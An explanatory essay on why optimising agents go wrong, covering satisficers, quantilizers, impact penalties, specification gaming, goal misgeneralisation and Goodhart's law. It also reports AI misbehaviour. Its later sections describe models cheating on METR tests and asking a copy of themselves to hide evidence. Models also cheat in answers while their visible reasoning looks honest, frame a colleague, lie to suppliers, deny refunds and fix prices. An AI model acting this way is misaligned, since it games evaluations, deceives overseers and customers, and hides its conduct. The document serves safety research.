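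Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggested fixed limits instead of charges. One proposal would cap the energy an AI could use, so that it could become very intelligent but not fill the universe with paperclips. Another would limit its computing cycles, confine it to a set area and let it stop when it was between 89% and 95% certain. These limits would restrict the damage as long as the agent couldn't get around them.

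A deadline removes the reason for endless checking. Suppose the score depends only on whether a tonne of gold is in the vault at noon on Friday. Nothing the agent does later can change the score, so after noon it has no reason to recount the gold or guard it. It also has no reason to open a mine that would take ten years to produce anything. But it might still rob a bank to meet the deadline, and afterwards it would have no reason to switch off any machines it had left running.

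Developers can also build a short horizon into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic" training, in which developers never adjust a system based on results beyond a limited time. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues on language models that first write tests for a program and then write the program. A model could learn to write easy tests because its program would pass them later. Under myopic training, an overseer's approval counts in favour of the tests, and the program's later success does not. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can prevent such multi-step tricks. But the overseer still has to recognise a bad test.

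### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. More precisely, it has a threshold t, and a plan is acceptable if its expected score is at least t. The satisficer carries out one of the acceptable plans and has no preference among them.

With a threshold of 99%, the agent can order a tonne from a refinery that delivers 99% of the time and then stop. It has no reason to check the gold again or buy a spare tonne, so it need not harm anyone. But if it could seize a central bank's vault with a 99.9999% chance of success, that plan would also meet the threshold. The definition determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will choose. Bostrom made a similar objection to a 95% threshold. He saw no guarantee that a superintelligence would reach it in a way that people would find natural.

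It also matters whether the threshold applies to the average number of paperclips or to the number in each outcome. In Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the agent needs only an expected nine paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A reader pointed out that such an agent would also accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the average is ten. The reader preferred to count at most nine paperclips in each outcome before taking the average, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximises this capped score is a maximiser with a bounded goal, so it has the same reason to keep recounting.

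Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficer could meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer with the same abilities, so if any strategy meets the threshold, becoming a maximiser should meet it too. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

A reader gave an example in which a satisficer would have to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, and she is going on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which would raise the expected number to nine, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the show.

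Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to forbid this trick. That seems too strong, because a satisficer that can meet its threshold by telephoning a refinery doesn't need to rewrite itself, although it might. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, described people who look through their options until they find one that will do. An agent that looked at ordinary purchases first would stop there and never consider the bank vault. It would be safe because of the order in which it searched, and only as long as an ordinary plan could meet the threshold. If the company demanded a thousand tonnes by Friday, the agent would keep searching until it reached the extreme plans.

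### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that is much more likely to choose ordinary plans than extreme ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a "quantilizer". It works in four steps:

1. The designers choose a distribution of actions that they trust, for instance the actions that human managers would take, each weighted by how likely they would be to take it.
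2. The agent ranks those actions by how well it expects them to meet its objective.
3. It keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, it keeps the best 1%.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original weights.

The table applies this to the order for one tonne, using invented numbers.

| Plan | Chance that it works | How often trusted managers choose it | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
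|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the cheapest dealer | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy from an established refinery | 99% | 35% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy from two refineries in case one fails | 99.9% | 4.9999% | 49.999% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Seize a central bank's vault | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The managers fail to get the gold about 6% of the time. With q = 0.01, the agent fails about once in a thousand tries and robs the bank once in ten thousand. The maximiser robs the bank every time, to improve its chance of success very slightly.

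The quantilizer's safety guarantee comes from the third step. When the agent keeps a fraction q of the distribution, it multiplies the weight of each remaining action by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the trusted probability of an action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never less than zero. Adding up over all actions gives

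Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the managers had a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's risk at q = 0.01 would be at most 10<sup>−4</sup>. Nobody has to specify the disaster or write a rule against it. MIRI adds that no strategy within this limit on harm does better at the objective.

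*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilizing to picking from a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, while a search for the best-scoring apple might turn up the rotten one. The same logic answers Armstrong's worry. Managers rarely respond to an order for gold by building a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

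### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in fifty of the managers' actions is disastrous, the upper limit on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 is 200%, which gives no protection. Records of what people have done may also be a poor guide to what is safe for a machine with new abilities. A manager does no harm by writing a computer program that almost certainly won't work, but a superintelligence could choose from the few such programs that would work.

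Repeated use also increases the risk. If an agent fills 10,000 orders with a one in ten thousand risk of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The risk can grow much faster if the agent makes a separate draw for each step of a plan. With q = 0.01, each step can be 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of ten steps can be 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, times as likely. Ten slightly unusual decisions could add up to a plan that no manager would have carried out. MIRI says that Taylor's paper found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

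The quantilizer also gives up performance. With q = 0.01, it can do about as well as the best hundredth of what people would have tried, which is fine for buying gold but not much use for a problem no one has solved. Lowering q makes it more capable but weakens the guarantee by the same factor. If q were one in a million, the quantilizer in the table would rob the bank every time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that this kind of method is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because weaker optimisation limits all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful part.

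Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on the objective being wrong only by leaving out harm, and so overrating actions. If it can also leave out large benefits, the trusted actions may look safe on average because the benefits of some make up for the harm done by others. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and discard the rest. In that case, imitating people has the better guarantee.

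Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. A car had to reach a finish line on a hill but earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only to maximise the points parked on the hill, fell over or trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned from human play and did better than these agents.

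In the hopping robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so these experiments provide little evidence of how useful the guarantee is in practice. But they suggest that copying people's better attempts can avoid some of the damage done by a bad objective.

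Training remains a difficulty with more capable systems. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one proponent of risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Their alternative is an agent that values each additional resource less than the last. It would still maximise, but would prefer a safe, modest payment to a risky attempt to take everything.

### Penalising large effects

Quantilizers limit harm by staying close to what people do. An impact penalty instead lets the agent look for new plans but takes points off for changing the world too much. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an agent without this penalty might kick a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room. Its designers didn't think to forbid this and couldn't have listed every such accident.

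Turner's method is called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could achieve them if it did nothing. Any difference counts against the action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula:

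R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and the scale makes their sizes comparable. The designers choose λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the three auxiliary goals are mining copper, painting walls and moving crates, and the agent would score 0.50 on each if it did nothing. Buying a tonne of gold uses some money and lowers each score to 0.49, for a total penalty of 0.03. Building a robot army to seize the bank raises each score to 0.90, for a penalty of 1.2. With λ and the scale both set to 1, buying from two refineries scores 0.999 − 0.03 = 0.969, and seizing the bank scores about −0.2.

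The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power. A robot army would be useful for nearly any goal, so acquiring one carries a large penalty even if the agent intends to use it only for gold. Disabling an off switch can carry a large penalty for the same reason. If the company is about to press the switch, doing nothing would leave the agent unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, while disabling the switch would keep it able to achieve them all.

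Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that the method made agents behave cautiously and still do their tasks, even when the auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about what the designers wanted. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one once somebody corrects it. A factory robot that has already smashed the equipment it needs can't do the right task even after it is corrected.

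The first experiments used small grid worlds. Turner's thesis reports that the method also worked in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The method took little extra computing and didn't make the agents worse at their tasks. These results are encouraging, but none of the agents was clever enough to look for a way around the penalty.

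A cleverer agent might build a second machine to do the work. The formula measures only what the first agent could do. If the second machine ignored the first agent's orders and stayed out of its way, the first agent's abilities would hardly change, and the penalty would stay small while the second machine dug up the hillside. Designers would have to count the abilities of every machine the agent creates or influences, which is much harder to define.

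The penalty can also block useful work. Curing a common disease would change what many people and machines could do, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from damage. In the bank example, the agent buys the gold if λ is between about 0.001 and 33, does nothing if λ is higher, and seizes the vault if λ is lower. Designers of a real system wouldn't know these limits in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* criticises the original method for having no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee of how often the agent will break a safety limit. The agent also has to work out the best it could do on every auxiliary goal, which is itself hard.

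### Are ordinary tasks limited already?

In an online exchange about an AI that supplies gold, one participant argued that the trouble comes from the vague instruction. By contrast, a chess program has the concrete task of picking a move by evaluating positions on the board. More intelligence makes it play better, but its objective contains nothing about the outside world, so it has no reason to seize computers or hypnotise its opponent. The participant thought designers could limit other systems in much the same way.

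Another participant replied that this gives up what makes a general intelligence worth building, and compared it to promising to make nuclear weapons safe by ensuring they can't sustain fission or fusion.

The chess program is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent system will try to gather resources. But it is safe because it considers only moves on a board, not because winning a game is a small goal. An agent that buys gold must deal with sellers, banks and lorry drivers, so it could consider plans to deceive them. Many useful jobs, such as designing a part or checking a proof, are closer to chess. For these, limiting what the system can consider and do may be more reliable than limiting how much it should achieve.

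A reader of *Superintelligence 12* tried to put the limits into the order itself by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disrupting the normal course of the world. The reader argued that a machine unable to understand these limits could hardly be expected to understand the instruction to make paperclips.

That was easier to dispute in 2014, when "as usual" seemed much harder to define than a paperclip. Every purchase changes the world a little, and Yudkowsky thought no short wish could contain the sort of judgement needed to decide which changes matter. Language models now handle both parts of the order reasonably well, which strengthens the reader's case, but a machine can interpret an order correctly without having the goal of carrying it out.

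A real order can also be large even though it is limited. If a company asked for exactly a billion tonnes of gold, an agent that stopped once it had filled the order would still have dug up about a twenty-sixth of the Earth's continental crust.

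## Two video games: a misleading score and a wrongly learned goal

The gold maximiser pursues exactly the objective its company gave it. Developers of trained systems can't count on that, because they don't type a goal into the machine. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to do more of whatever earned the reward. Developers can reward the wrong thing, or they can reward the right thing and still end up with a program that pursues something else. Researchers often explain the difference with two old experiments on simple video games.

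### A boat that goes in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that the company trained on this score. They had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

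The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why circling can score more than finishing the race. Suppose a boat that finishes the race hits 40 targets worth 100 points each, so it ends with 4,000 points and can score no more. A boat circling in the lagoon scores 300 points a lap, so it passes that total on its fourteenth lap and keeps scoring.

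Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which is given for steps towards a goal so that an agent learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best. A safer design gives every spot on the course a value that rises towards the finish, and rewards the agent by the change in value as it moves. Moving from a spot with a value of 30 to one with a value of 40 adds 10 to the agent's total reward, and drifting back subtracts 10, so a lap of the lagoon that ends where it began adds nothing.

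Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies. An agent that copied human players would finish the race, because nearly all of them try to. A person could occasionally rate the agent's play, and even a few ratings might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many racing games and learn what such games usually reward. They warned, though, that if driving off the road carries a small penalty in most games, this agent might act as if the penalty were small in all of them.

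### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, of 10, which is exactly what the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

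In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward every time, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast this with an agent that loses its skills in the new setting, which is usually less dangerous because it doesn't do anything very effectively.

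The researchers could not yet tell whether the agent had learned to go right or to head for the end wall, so they built levels where it could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. But the training method also produces a critic, a part of the program that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just in front of the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the part of the program that chose the agent's moves.

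The agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to seek the coin through further training on the altered levels, without any information about rewards there.

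The first two remedies worked because the researchers already knew which two things to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and was then made to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer who hadn't thought of the question would not have known to include red lines.

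Their test with keys and chests is closer to the gold story. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes also chased the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal, but the agent behaved as if it were the final goal.

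A badly designed reward can produce the same hoarding. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives the agent a large reward M but sends it back for a very long wait. If the designers also give a reward of M/20 for each turn spent at a useful halfway stage, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. With a wait of 100 turns, for instance, pursuing the real goal yields only about M/100 per turn on average.

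### Why the difference matters

The boat is a case of specification gaming, because it met the stated objective in a way that defeated its purpose. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by how well the agent scores on the reward it trained on. An agent that games its specification scores well, as the boat did, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores badly, like the agent that ran past the coin.

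Researchers often blur the two problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. This is unhelpful because the two problems need different remedies. Rewriting CoinRun's reward wouldn't have helped, since the reward was already right. Training the boat on many more courses wouldn't have helped if each had a lagoon where it could score more points than by racing.

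### Goodhart's law

The boat is a standard illustration of an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The usual modern wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people played CoastRunners to win, their points were probably a fair guide to how well they had raced.

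David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways for a measure to fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* illustrates one of them with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone, and the same coach can make all four mistakes:

- Regressional: height goes only loosely with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually play less well than their height suggests.
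- Extremal: the relationship changes outside the normal range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the coach could make the team taller by handing out thick-soled shoes, which would do nothing for its play.
- Adversarial: candidates who know the rule could put on thick soles before the coach measures them.

How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is an error. Suppose a mining company ranks sites by a test of their gold content, and that G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ<sub>G</sub>² and σ<sub>ξ</sub>². The average true value of a site with the reading m is then

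E[G | M = m] = m × σ<sub>G</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>G</sub>² + σ<sub>ξ</sub>²)

If the two variances are equal, half of any unusually high reading is luck. The company will be disappointed, but the site with the highest reading is still its best choice. This changes if the test occasionally makes enormous errors, more extreme than any real difference between sites. Then the highest readings are mostly mistakes, and under some conditions a higher reading among the top sites goes with less gold. So pushing harder on a measure doesn't always make things worse; it depends on whether the measure has rare, huge errors for a search to find.

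The lagoon and the gas explosion that the Outcome Pump picked out were both errors of that sort. Language models provide a milder example. If well-informed answers also tend to be longer, a program that rates answers may learn to reward length, and a model that trains on its ratings will produce longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to explain the causal version. Its experiments left out the adversarial version because the models of the time weren't capable of it.

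### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Goodhart's law explains why a measure stops tracking a goal, but not why the result would be catastrophic rather than disappointing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the result would be catastrophic. In its model, people value several features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them.

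Take a region with 18 units of land and energy, which it can use to mine gold, grow food or keep the air clean. Each doubling of the units devoted to a good is worth one point to the people who live there, and each halving costs them a point:

value = log<sub>2</sub>(gold) + log<sub>2</sub>(farmland) + log<sub>2</sub>(clean air)

An agent whose objective counts only gold starts moving units into mining.

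| Gold | Farmland | Clean air | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 17.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −15.8 |

At first the agent does some good, because the region was short of gold. People stay better off than they were at the start until the amount of gold passes five times the original. After that they lose more and more. Near the end, the agent keeps halving the farmland and air, even though each halving takes two points from people and adds almost no gold.

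Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any amount one cares to name, under these conditions:

1. More of every good is always better for people.
2. The goods draw on shared resources, so that at the limit more of one means less of another.
3. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse for people. Formally, the states that are both possible and worth at least u to people form a closed and bounded set, whatever the value of u.
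4. At least one omitted good can fall low enough to do the damage.
5. The machine keeps the same objective and pushes it as high as the world allows.

The third condition usually holds when each extra unit of a good is worth less to people than the last, or costs more to produce. If it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that some incomplete objectives can be pursued forever without ruin. The fourth matters in the example too. If the last unit of farmland and the last unit of clean air are out of the agent's reach, the value stops falling at 4.0. (The minus sign means little in practice, since people without food or air would be dead well before the bottom row.)

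Adding farmland to the objective doesn't solve the problem. The agent would then split nearly everything between gold and farmland, nine units each, and leave almost nothing for clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Optimising any two of these eventually left the designers worse off than at the start. This makes Yudkowsky's point about the complexity of human values more worrying, because in this model leaving one value out of the objective can do as much harm as leaving out many.

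In the model, there are also ways to avoid this harm. If the agent had to leave farmland and air exactly as they were, it could do no harm, but it could do good only if the region had spare units. With six spare units, it could raise gold from 2 to 8 and the total value from 7 to 9. People could also run the agent for short periods and change its objective in between, stopping it at six units of each good. This works only if the agent doesn't waste what it takes, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its objective. If the agent might ruin the farmland for a tiny amount of gold, it is safe only if people switch it off at once.

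### From a lagoon to a planet

For both the boat and the gold maximiser, the objective leaves things out and the search exploits the omission. The omitted-goods model adds that the goods in the objective and those left out depend on the same resources, which explains how a machine could destroy all farmland without aiming to.

But the boat did not do most of what makes the gold maximiser frightening. It gathered no resources, did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, and could do no damage outside the game because all it could do was steer. The theorem describes a machine that has already optimised its objective as far as possible, so it is not evidence that a real machine could get that far. Someone who accepts both results can still doubt that a superintelligence would have unlimited ambitions, or that it would overcome human opposition.

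Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether any model could settle the matter. They state a hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. Even a sceptic could accept this weak version, because it doesn't specify how extreme the pursuit must be or whether a machine could pursue a goal that far.

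The usual argument for the hypothesis has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take things apart for resources. People depend on their surroundings, so they would die if the machine took enough apart. Finally, restrictions on a powerful machine will fail, because the real world offers so many ways round them. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot that has to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper from its own parts, damage its cameras so it can't see the circle, or use a trick that nobody foresaw.

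A model can test this argument only if it includes everything the argument depends on. It could not use ready-made labels for things like people and harm, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining them. The machine would have to be able to dismantle almost anything and have at least one way round its restrictions, and some outcome would have to represent human extinction. CoastRunners does not qualify because, although a crash might count as the death of the boat's captain, nothing in the game could count as human extinction.

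Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to fail it too. The model represents farmland as a number, so it can't show whether people could define farmland for a machine. They assume that the objective leaves something out, and the sceptic may be disputing that assumption.

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the required features would be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. An experiment could replace the proof, but it might require building the dangerous machine. They conclude that present scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. This excuses people who predict disaster from producing a demonstration, which is what Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained about, but it also makes a well-behaved toy system poor evidence of safety. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study those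 separately.

They are also doubtful about updating the objective as the machine runs. If people keep correcting a machine according to whether they approve of its work, their long-term approval becomes the new target, and the machine can over-optimise that as well.

### Paperclips and squiggles

All of these models assume that the machine pursues the objective its designers chose, however bad that objective is. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this is too optimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. On this view, nobody can currently build a gold maximiser on purpose. A company that rewarded a machine for gold might get one that pursued something else that had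 accompanied gold in training, such as a high reading on a set of scales.

Their main analogy is evolution, which Langosco and colleagues also use. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their children. With modern technology, they make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraceptives.

This is why some writers now speak of a "squiggle maximiser". Yudkowsky has said that by "paperclip maximiser" he meant a machine whose training leaves it valuing some tiny molecular shape that nobody asked for, and which might happen to look like a paperclip. Many readers had instead pictured a factory machine told to make paperclips, and concluded that people should be careful what they ask for. The forum LessWrong has since renamed its wiki entry "squiggle maximiser".

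If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gold wish would fail differently, but the planet would be no safer, because making squiggles would take matter and energy just as making gold would. More careful orders, such as asking for one tonne instead of as much as possible, would be of little use, because they help only if the order determines what the machine pursues.

CoinRun shows that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but it gives much weaker support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces more or less arbitrary goals. "Go right" is an understandable goal for an agent whose coin was always on the right, and a few altered levels were enough to correct it. Language models also usually do what their users mean, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that goals are arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that one difference between training and later use, unlike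 the position of a coin, is very hard to remove, because a developer can't safely let a superintelligence practise in a world where nobody can stop it. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't show how far the machine's goal would be from the intended one.

### Cheating in current models

Language models now exploit flaws in how they are scored, as the boat did, but with more ingenuity. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal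 the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other tests and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models. The wording of the tasks may also have affected how often the model cheated.

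This is close to the adversarial failure that models in 2022 weren't capable of. It is harder to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the boat or the agent in CoinRun. Like the boat, it may have been rewarded for cheating that nobody noticed. Or, like the CoinRun agent, it may have been rewarded only for honest solutions and still learned to make tests pass by any means. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the training rewarded. In July, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using CoinRun as one of their opening examples. A language model has no coin to move, so they changed what it believes instead.

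METR found some comfort in how openly the model misbehaved. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR published this judgement about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It added that a sudden improvement in behaviour could be bad news, because models might have learned to hide what they do. OpenAI had reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

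Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks might also behave worse elsewhere. They argue that any reward reduces complicated human wishes to a simple score, and suggest that a model that keeps exploiting the difference between the two learns a general habit of treating whoever grades it as something to manipulate.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them anyway under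 most training settings.

The wider effects were much less consistent. In the four worst runs of this version, the models' overall rate of misbehaviour in other tests was 4% to 6.4%. In another version, the models first read about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. One small model then framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that gave it the chance, but its overall rate of misbehaviour was only 12.8%. Two of the four models never learned to cheat. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined both versions, the largest model cheated but misbehaved less than before in the other tests. Reading the documents had made two models behave worse before any model had a chance to cheat, so cheating can't account for all of the harm.

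Models can also learn to cheat from other models. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, keeping those that pass an automatic check. If cheating can fool the check, answers that cheat will be kept too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), 1.2% of the training examples collected this way contained cheating, which the stronger model had produced without being prompted to.

Someone who reads only a model's written reasoning can miss cheating in its answers. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked honestly at the problem in its reasoning, then cheated in its answer without mentioning it. This happened more often when the training heavily penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Such a penalty is a common precaution, but here it may have made the cheating harder to see.

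## Language models given a single target: experiments

Researchers can't give the gold wish to a superintelligence, but they can tell a language model to raise one number as far as possible and watch what it does. Most such tests put the target in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. Training has also taught the model habits, such as honesty and obedience, that the gold maximiser lacks. The interesting cases are therefore those in which these habits conflict with the target.

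### A vending machine and a bank balance

The experiment closest to the gold wish is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending machine to test whether they could handle a long job. Each step was simple, but the models often did worse as time went on. The paper also notes that the job involves acquiring money and managing resources, abilities that somebody could use to do harm.

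Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers who may try to exploit it. It starts with $500 and a prompt to do whatever it takes to have the largest possible bank balance at the end of the year. Its score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version, the Arena, rival agents run one machine each. *AutoVend* (2026) lists the Arena among several recent business simulations.

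In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reported that Claude offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. According to Claude World, the model's own review of the year listed avoiding refunds among its successes because this had saved hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40% discount from one supplier after falsely claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from them.

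Opus 4.6 also treated its rivals badly in the Arena. It recruited all three into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable mark-up to those desperate for stock.

The refund works like the farmland in the gold story. Paying it lowers the bank balance by $3.50, so an agent that ranks outcomes by its final balance alone will pay only if refusing would cost more than $3.50 in lost sales. In the last week of the year, it has hardly any future sales to lose, so it has little reason to pay.

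Some later models reportedly behaved better. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. If he is right, an agent could win without cheating. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 earned less and had given up the other tricks, but still fixed prices, though less often.

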